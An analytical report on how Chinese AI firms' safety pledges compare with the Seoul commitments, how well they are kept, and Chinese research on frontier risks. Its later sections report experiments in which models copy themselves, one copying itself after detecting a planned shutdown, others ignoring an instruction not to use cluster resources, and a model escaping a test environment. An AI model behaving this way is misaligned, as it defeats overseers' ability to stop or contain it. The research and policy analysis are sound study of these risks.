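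The second promise is to test models before each release or update, using red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. For large models, companies will give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A model could pass every test in these areas without the company finding out whether it can help someone make a weapon or copy itself to another server.

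The third and fourth promises cover data and infrastructure. Companies promised to watch for data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data), encrypt business data and control who can see it. They also promised to run regular penetration tests, in which experts try to break into their systems, and to prepare an emergency response to security incidents. Some of these measures would help against frontier risk by making it harder to steal a dangerous model, but their stated aims are mostly to keep training data accurate and to protect trade secrets and users' privacy.

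In the fifth promise, the companies commit to being transparent about their safety measures and about each model's abilities, limits and risks. In the sixth, they commit to researching the safety of new applications, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied AI, such as robots. This is the only mention of anything like loss of control in the six promises, and it doesn't require the companies to act on what they find.

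### How the two sets of commitments compare

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Throughout development and deployment, by a specialised team |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, undefined |
| If risk stays too high | No development or deployment | No stated consequence |
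| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before release or update, with priority to general abilities and particular fields |
| Published safety policy | Yes, by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no set document or deadline |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data | No clause on users' or training data | Protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access |
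| Protection from attack | Security for unreleased model weights, including against insiders | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident response |
| Loss of control | Not named | Research on "uncontrollable elements" |

The last row is an exception to the general pattern. The Chinese companies came closer than the Seoul signatories to naming loss of control, but a Seoul signatory that chose to set a threshold for it would have promised much more.

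Open-source release is a more serious gap. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, so the most effective precaution is to test the model first and withhold it if necessary. The Seoul halt promise would cover that decision, because releasing weights is one way of deploying a model. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the AIIA signatories explicitly mention open-source models, but they leave each company to decide what is appropriate. As Singer notes, Chinese companies are especially competitive in this part of the market, so a strict rule would have hurt them more.

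Singer thinks the AIIA drafters took their inspiration directly from Seoul, citing similar promises and sometimes identical language. The English texts support this. The Seoul signatories promise to report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The AIIA signatories promise clear information about "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups end a list of promises by offering to use AI to help with the great challenges facing the world or society.

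These two parallels come from the introduction to the Seoul text, where companies affirm current best practices, not from its numbered clauses. The drafters borrowed more selectively from the clauses, keeping risk management throughout a model's life and the assignment of responsibility but leaving out the thresholds and the commitment to halt. Singer somewhat overstates the resemblance by writing that both groups promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. The AIIA promise on testing does not mention severity.

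Singer sees the borrowing as part of a pattern in which China starts a domestic project, in the party's own vocabulary, shortly before it moves closer to an international one. In November 2023, two weeks after launching its Global AI Governance Initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI summit. Singer argues that governance ideas need traceable Chinese roots to stay legitimate in China. If Singer is right, a Chinese company's choice of the domestic pledge over the foreign one is weak evidence of how seriously it takes the risks.

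### Why the red lines are missing

The drafters probably had not overlooked thresholds. The Seoul text had been public for seven months, and Zhipu had signed it. Concordia AI reports that CAICT later asked the signatories for details of their safety work and, in doing so, referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both safety policies built around thresholds.

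Singer suggests a possible economic explanation. The Chinese government wants AI to boost growth, and it was trying to show that it welcomed the technology after its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years. Red lines might have looked too restrictive. This explanation fits TC260's practice of putting innovation first and leaving out stopping rules.

The omission may also be partly due to how different the seventeen signatories were. China Mobile is a telecoms operator and Megvii is best known for facial recognition, so a threshold for help with biological weapons would have had little relevance to either. A text that all seventeen could sign was likely to be general. If this is the main reason, the omission is weaker evidence of how DeepSeek or Alibaba regarded frontier risk.

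The government's wish to appear friendly to AI may have kept red lines out of a joint pledge in 2024, but later events suggest that Chinese companies were free to go further on their own. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, with red lines and a condition for withholding a model.

### The July 2025 version, and whether DeepSeek stayed away

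On 26 July 2025, CAICT presented a revised text, retitled the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the session. CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence "a pivotal moment" for frontier AI governance in China.

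Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the first five promises stayed the same. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and reducing risks. The sixth now includes preventing safety risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. Concordia AI sees this as a slightly greater focus on frontier safety, but points out that the drafters did not define the risks they meant.

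They also removed the passage on agents and embodied AI, which referred to "uncontrollable elements". The additions concern misuse by people, so the revised text is weaker on loss of control than the version it replaced. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new wording may reflect that concern, although it doesn't mention weapons.

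CAICT's announcement gives the text in both Chinese and English. The Chinese version describes self-discipline as a key to gaining the trust of society (*shehui*, 社会), while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community". The English version, at least, was clearly written partly with foreign opinion in mind. That gives CAICT a reason to issue such a text whether or not it is worried about frontier risk.

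The dispute is about who endorsed the new version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary on CnAISDA, describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from a "second round of commitments". It would be worrying if China's best-known AI start-up had refused to renew its promises within seven months. But one reader called the article highly misleading, saying that the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

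CAICT's announcement presents the new text as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, which are research bodies, and lists no company as a signatory. Yu released the text together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. If no companies were on the list, DeepSeek's absence is hardly notable.

The text is a set of seven finished promises rather than a work plan, and its drafters describe it as a code of conduct. The plan for future work is in a separate paragraph of the announcement, where CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice. "Signatory companies" probably means the companies that had signed the AIIA commitments, including DeepSeek.

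A website that CAICT and the AIIA launched around the same time may have caused some confusion. Concordia AI found five new signatories there: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. They brought the total from 17 to 22. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models, so their signatures add little to the evidence about frontier risk. Foreign experts often still use the earlier count. In February 2026, China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the scientist Yoshua Bengio, had highlighted the commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

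### The pledges of 2026

Chinese companies signed at least two joint pledges on AI agents in 2026. The first came from the country's internet industry association in July and is about privacy, covering how agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

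The second pledge is closer to frontier risk. On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, CAICT and a group of companies released a self-discipline convention on agent development. It has twenty founding organisations, including Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists its eight measures, several of which aim to help agents from different companies find one another, connect and work together.

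In a measure on safety, the founders say they will improve risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and circuit breakers for abnormal events. Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that the dangers they want to prevent range from agents that exceed their permissions and leaks of private data to behaviour that gets out of control (*xingwei shikong*, 行为失控). The circuit breakers resemble those in Framework 2.0, and the clause, like the framework, doesn't specify what should trip them.

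Tencent vice president Zhu Dianjun told the newspaper that the company's agents have defined identities and limited permissions, that people can monitor and stop them throughout a task, and that the system automatically blocks high-risk operations. These are standard computer security measures, like much of TC260's appendix on agents. The convention's founders also agree to oppose the use of agents for illicit business and exploitative algorithms, according to 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026).

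快科技 describes the convention as a way to carry out a government document on agents that called for stronger self-discipline in the industry. Companies so had a good reason to join even if they did not expect an agent to escape human control. Press reports name only some of the twenty founders, and those named do not include DeepSeek or any of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

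## Have the companies kept their promises?

In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance worldwide was "patchy". Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no published safety policy in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. DeepSeek published a policy in December 2026 but had never signed the Seoul commitments.

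The AIIA commitments are much harder to break, because they contain no thresholds and few deadlines. A company can say it has complied if it has any safety team and runs any test before each release. It is therefore more useful to ask what the companies have let outsiders see than whether they have kept these promises.

### Safety policies and thresholds

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published the kind of policy the Seoul signatories promised. The list is recent enough to include Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025. It covers twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories and none of the three Chinese ones.

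Late signing doesn't explain the gap, because Magic and Nvidia joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI, and both American companies are on METR's list. The list also includes Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Magic is a start-up, so a company didn't have to be large or American to be on it. Still, three Chinese companies are a small sample, and five non-Chinese signatories were also missing from the list, including the French company Mistral.

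Z.ai may have an internal policy that partly keeps its promise. In a survey for the 2025 index, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a written rule to notify a regulator promptly if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. But the term "unacceptable-risk" appears in the institute's entries on both companies, so it probably comes from the survey question, and Z.ai may not have defined such a threshold. If it has, it hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell when a model exceeds the threshold or whether Z.ai changes it when a profitable model gets close.

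DeepSeek's policy is the main change since 2025. It sets red lines and subjects the company's strongest models to stricter review before open release, as 刘 reported. The AIIA commitments require none of this, so DeepSeek wasn't fulfilling an overdue promise. That makes the policy somewhat better evidence of concern than the same document would be from Z.ai. But the policy is too new for DeepSeek to have a record of following it, and the company wrote it while the Chinese government was considering limits on the release of advanced models.

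### Testing before release

Both pledges include testing before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether their latest flagship model was the same version that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. This matters because a developer that keeps training after the tests may release a model with abilities that nobody has checked. Zhipu answered yes in July 2025. xAI and OpenAI also answered yes, but the institute had only the companies' word for all three answers.

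Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), which describes its flagship model of August 2026, gives scores on sixteen benchmarks. Three measure how well the model finds or exploits software flaws, so Z.ai did disclose results on one dangerous ability, but it presents them as achievements alongside its coding scores. The card has no results on whether the model refuses harmful requests, deceives its testers or helps people make weapons.

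Moonshot signed neither pledge, so it did not break a promise by releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026. A joint test by British and US government bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The two bodies published this finding four days before the date by which Moonshot had planned to release the weights. Moonshot went ahead with the release, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

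### What CAICT's disclosures add

In July 2025 CAICT gathered disclosures on how the AIIA signatories were carrying out their commitments, which include transparency. The disclosures are the companies' own descriptions of their safety work, not inspection findings. CAICT also has an interest in keeping the companies involved, since it organised the pledge and depends on their cooperation.

DeepSeek reportedly responded to CAICT, but it did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. A Chinese company may well be more willing to report to an academy under its own industry ministry than to an American nonprofit, so foreign analysts should be careful not to assume that a company that doesn't answer them doesn't answer anyone.

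DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can test claims about how those models behave. Outsiders can't check claims about internal reviews, staffing or tests before release, because only the company has the records. CAICT's own safety tests might help, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous, so readers can't compare them with a particular company's disclosures.

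Some ordinary commercial practices also fit badly with the promise of transparency. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai let the public use a model called Ox Alpha and confirmed only after it became popular that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3. Until then, users could not look up who had made the model or what its maker knew about its risks.

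### Safety teams

Companies in both groups promised to make someone responsible for safety. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had 20 to 30 full-time technical safety staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but it preferred not to disclose the teams' missions. Post-training is the later stage of development that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, and Z.ai credits it with every improvement in GLM-5.3 over its predecessor. Some of these staff may therefore spend much of their time making the model more capable.

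The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the group's security team. The institute also found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Much less is known about Tencent and MiniMax, which the institute does not grade. In its comments to the press on agent safety, Tencent described controls on a product but did not say who can stop a release.

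| Company | Pledge signed | Published safety policy | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Seoul and AIIA | None by June 2026 | Says it has 20–30 technical safety staff and a rule on notifying a regulator |
| MiniMax | Seoul and AIIA | Not on METR's list | No Future of Life Institute grade |
| DeepSeek | AIIA | Summary with red lines, December 2026 | Reportedly made a disclosure to CAICT |
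| Alibaba | AIIA | None by June 2026 | Two safety groups; some disclosure of misaligned behaviour |
| Tencent | AIIA | Not on METR's list | No Future of Life Institute grade; describes controls on its agents |
| Moonshot | Neither | Not on METR's list | Reports how far it reduced a model's hacking ability |

### How the Future of Life Institute grades them

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most systematic outside comparison of these companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded nine companies. Each expert judged the companies against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. An A is worth 4.0 and an F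 is worth 0.

| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.65) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
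| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

Anthropic scored highest of the nine companies, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all ahead of the Chinese companies. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Z.ai had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba had stayed at D-. The reviewers criticised all three Chinese companies for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

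One objection is that this method rewards companies more for what they publish than for what they do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research and company disclosures. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, which might have supplied missing information. A company that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private could get the same grade as one that does no testing.

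The grades give the objection some support. Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where several indicators are standard tests of how models behave. They beat Meta in that category, where it got a D-. They failed risk assessment, where reviewers depend more on what a company reveals about its own testing. But publishing a policy was not enough to earn a good grade, since xAI had a published framework and still finished below Z.ai and Alibaba, which had none.

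The objection matters less for Z.ai, because its promises in Seoul included publication. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made that promise, and their grades are weaker evidence about what they do in private. The reviewers also attribute the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, so even the few points these companies got on safety frameworks may reflect obedience to the state more than their own concern.

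### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Actions that require a company to give something up would be better evidence than any of these documents. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

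The two-week delay could have given software maintainers some time to fix security flaws before attackers had the same tool. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 such flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It acknowledged that this protection ends when the delay does. The weights are now public, and the model card lists about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

The two-week delay probably did Z.ai little harm. It kept the model and its publicity, and gave up only a short period of wider use in a market where new models arrive every few weeks. It also announced no test result that would have led it to cancel the release. A company with such a rule would risk losing the whole product rather than two weeks of wider use.

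Z.ai also had commercial reasons to make the announcement. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises it to security firms, which are potential customers. Z.ai published scores showing GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Hugging Face had already used the previous model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after the guardrails on US models hindered its work.

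Z.ai's account of how the problem arose is not entirely convincing either. In the model card, it calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But according to Axios, Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. The company may not have expected such fast progress, but it must have expected the model to get better at hacking. A developer worried mainly about misuse could have left out this training.

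It also had a political motive. In July, China's Commerce Ministry had called in Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models, including the option of barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. A company that markets itself on open models would want to show officials that it could manage a risky release without a ban. The Trump administration also seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models at the time.

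### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot gave up more in October, when it removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

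Unlike in Z.ai's case, waiting would not restore what Moonshot had given up. Moonshot planned to release a model that was worse at a skill that rivals advertise and some customers want, and it presumably paid to train at least part of a second version for the comparison. But the loss was limited, because K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor on the same test, and buyers who want a coding assistant may not notice the difference. People who download the weights could also restore some of the missing ability by training the model on hacking data.

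Moonshot gave a rule for its decision, saying it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to a threshold than anything in the AIIA commitments, but the limit is relative. It rises each time a competitor releases a better hacking model, so if every developer adopted the rule, each could still match the others' advances. The rule also wouldn't restrict a company whose models are behind the frontier.

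Chinese regulation is an obvious alternative explanation. The week before the announcement, Beijing proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft probably came too late to be the cause, since a developer has to filter data before training on it. But RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials had been discussing possible restrictions on advanced models, including open ones, with Chinese companies since at least early July. Moonshot may therefore have anticipated the rules.

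Moonshot was also under foreign pressure. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, US officials had accused it of illegally training Kimi K3 on the output of an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denied, and had suggested restricting Chinese models. The British and American findings on Kimi K3's weak safeguards were public, as was the model's escape from a British test environment. Moonshot therefore had good reason to look responsible, whatever its founders believed.

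Even so, Moonshot's filtering is better evidence of concern than Z.ai's delay, because an indifferent company would have been less likely to make a lasting change to its product. But it is mostly evidence of concern about misuse. Both companies were responding to the danger that people would use their models for hacking, which had become pressing for governments and customers by mid-2026. Less hacking ability might also make it harder for a model to break out of a test environment, but neither company gave loss of control as its reason.

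### ByteDance's new department

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance, which signed the AIIA commitments through Volcano Engine, created a department at the same level in the company as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) used the word "safety" for it, which made it look like a very large investment in safety. But Cheng, in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, translated the name as "data and security". The translations probably differ because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

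Cheng describes a unit of around 1,000 people whose core function is supplying data for all of ByteDance's foundation models, so either title is misleading. The unit sets data standards, buys and cleans data, generates artificial data and checks quality. One of the teams that went into it had included security and compliance staff, and its head, Adam Wang, used to run platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok. But ByteDance built the unit mainly by merging existing data teams, and the company wants better data so that it can compete without copying other companies' models.

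The department is expensive, but a company indifferent to AI risk would have almost as much reason to create it as a worried one. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed a new ByteDance safety department among its topics, and that department may be a separate unit. If so, its value as evidence of concern would depend on how many of its staff work on severe risks and whether they can delay a model over the product teams' objections.

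### Western companies under the same test

Western signatories have done better than Chinese ones at publishing policies, but publication is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments. Cumming (2025) announced the December 2025 index in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, reporting that practice lagged behind promises across the industry, not only in China. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

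The Seoul promise to halt has no exception for competition, but signatories may openly revise their approach, so these changes don't necessarily break the commitments. They do suggest that companies gave up little by writing a pause clause, since they could remove it when it started to matter.

xAI is a good example of how far a published policy can mislead. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded its framework as substantially implemented, relying on the company's own survey response. By July 2026 the institute's reviewers had concluded that no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Mistral had published no framework at all and came last in the index. Anyone who takes Z.ai's missing policy as proof of indifference should say the same of Mistral.

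Some American companies have given up more business when releasing dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, which turns away customers for as long as the requirement lasts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this standing restriction with Z.ai's temporary one. The American companies also had other motives, since the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026.

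They also had an easier choice than Z.ai or Moonshot. A company that keeps its weights private can admit a few customers, watch what they do and let in more later, all while charging for access. A company that releases its weights can't control access this way afterward, and withholding them permanently would mean giving up what it is known for. Z.ai would have to give up more than OpenAI to match the American restrictions, so its failure to do so is weaker evidence of indifference. For the same reason, if DeepSeek ever holds back a finished model under its new policy, that would be stronger evidence of concern.

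## Do Chinese laboratories test for the dangers the frameworks name?

Chinese laboratories test for many of the dangers the frameworks name. Since late 2024, researchers at Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have tested whether models copy themselves, deceive people or help with weapons and cyberattacks. Some of their published results made Alibaba's models look riskier than Anthropic's. But no public evidence links any of this work to a delayed or altered release.

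### Why a test is better evidence than a warning

Testing a model for self-replication takes much more work than adding self-replication to a list of risks. A laboratory needs researchers, computing power and an environment in which the model can misbehave without doing harm. The result may also be unwelcome. No Chinese company looks bad when TC260 warns that AI might copy itself, but Alibaba may well mind a paper reporting that its model did so in nine trials out of ten. An institution that didn't care about the danger would have less reason to do this work and risk such a result.

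Chinese laboratories could have reasons to test for these dangers even if they weren't worried about them. Academics need publications, and a frightening result attracts more attention than a reassuring one. A state-backed laboratory may want work that it can show alongside that of the British and American institutes. The tests are also better evidence of concern among the researchers and their funders than at the Cyberspace Administration of China or the companies.

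Concordia AI counted about 18 papers a month on frontier safety from Chinese institutions in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. It also listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests of frontier risks.

Some of these tests covered frontier risk only marginally. In April 2024, CAICT and the AIIA launched a benchmark on ethics, data security and content security. It included questions on AI "consciousness", such as whether a model had anti-human inclinations. A model's answers to such questions are poor evidence of how it would act with access to a computer, which is what the Fudan researchers examined.

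### The Fudan experiments

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed on five red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing, including one on autonomous replication. That December, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two fairly ordinary models had already crossed that line.

They counted a trial as a success if a running AI system created a copy of itself with the same functions, without human help, and the copy kept running separately from the original. They chose two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A system built on a closed model such as OpenAI's cannot copy itself in this sense, because the model stays on the company's servers and the company can switch off both the original and the copy.

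Each system had ten attempts at the task. The one using Llama succeeded in five and the one using Qwen in nine, and neither ever refused. These results show that both systems could do the task at least some of the time, but ten attempts are too few to estimate their success rates precisely. For the Llama system, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

The task was easy, however, because the researchers told the system to copy itself, gave it access to its own files and supplied a machine that could run the copy. The system did not have to break out of a company's network, pay for computers or hide from security staff. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence. The danger is a capable system that obtains machines nobody gave it and keeps running on them while people try to stop it.

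Pan and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had proposed a harder test, in which a system must earn money and acquire its own hardware, but left it to future work. They still warned that AI systems might take over more devices and "form an AI species". In their most alarming demonstration, a copy survived after the original shut down. But they had supplied the motive themselves, by adding code that instructed the system to copy itself when a shutdown signal arrived.

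OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for models stronger than either of the two the Fudan team tested. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the companies had mostly tested separate skills that self-replication requires, while the Fudan team tested the whole process and gave its models somewhat better planning software.

In March 2025, the team expanded the work in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), testing 32 models, including some from Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Eleven could replicate themselves. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The smaller model can run on a personal computer.

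The second paper also partly answers the objection that the models only followed instructions. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report cases in which it then copied itself without explicit instruction. They designed the scenario to see whether this could happen, so it does not show how often a system would do the same in ordinary use.

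### Measuring the tendency to copy

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to measure more carefully the risk that a model would copy itself when it shouldn't. They argued that earlier studies had instead measured whether a model could copy itself.

The researchers tested 21 models without telling them to copy themselves. In one scenario, each model ran an online service and had to keep it fast as demand changed. Starting a few more copies is a normal way to do this, so the researchers checked whether the model started more than it needed. In another scenario, the model had to keep a service running under threat of termination.

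Their risk score combines three measurements:

risk = S × (½ × O + ½ × N)

Here S is the share of trials in which the model copied itself, O is the share in which it made too many copies, and N is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves in every trial, so a test of ability alone would have rated them the same. Claude never made more copies than the job required and had an N of about 0.1, so its score was 1 × (0 + 0.05), or 0.05. Qwen always made too many copies and had an N close to 1, so its score was 1.00.

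The table gives results for some of the models in the first scenario, with ten trials each.

| Model | Developer | Trials with copying | Trials with too many copies | Total copies | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 100% | 100% | 66 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Alibaba | 100% | 80% | 38 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 90% | 60% | 32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 100% | 10% | 38 | 0.55 |
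| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 100% | 10% | 20 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Meta | 70% | 0% | 11 | 0.00 |

Alibaba's models did worst, but DeepSeek's scored close to Anthropic's and lower than both of OpenAI's, so the results don't divide neatly by country. More than half the models in the study showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication.

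That phrase may mislead, because in this scenario Qwen2.5-72B was doing its assigned job badly rather than trying to escape. It started between six and seven copies per trial on average when two were enough, which wasted computing power. This would count as *shikong* in the broad Chinese sense, but it is far from AI competing with humans for control.

A follow-up experiment is more relevant to human control because it tested whether models would obey a prohibition. The researchers repeated the first task but told four of the models not to use the computing cluster's resources, an instruction that conflicted with their job of keeping the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely, and o4-mini copied itself in only 20% of trials. But Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial, and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, did so in 90%.

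### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which includes the stopping rule that TC260's framework lacks. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

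The drafters set the lines by considering where people use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can correct mistakes in laboratory work is more dangerous if terrorists can use it and nobody monitors their requests. This method suits unreleased models better than TC260's five grades do.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first results the same month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, including six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten are from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

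| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
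| Collusion between AI systems | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line in any area. The 18 models included two that Fudan researchers had said seven months earlier were past the self-replication red line. The two teams defined the red line differently: at Fudan, a model crossed it by copying itself on request, while the Shanghai team reserved red for outcomes it considered intolerable. A headline that a Chinese laboratory has found models over a red line, or found none, therefore means little without the laboratory's definition of the line.

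None of the Shanghai results for Chinese models was red, so no developer had to stop anything, and it remains unclear whether the laboratory would announce that a leading Chinese model had failed. The laboratory also left its own InternLM models out of the 18 it tested, although the Fudan team had tested three InternLM models. Publishing a bad result for one of its own models would have been stronger evidence of concern than publishing any result for Alibaba's.

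Most of the models were rated yellow for their ability to persuade, which under the framework meant that their deployment should be controlled. But the weights of the Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral models were already public, so it was too late to control how they were deployed.

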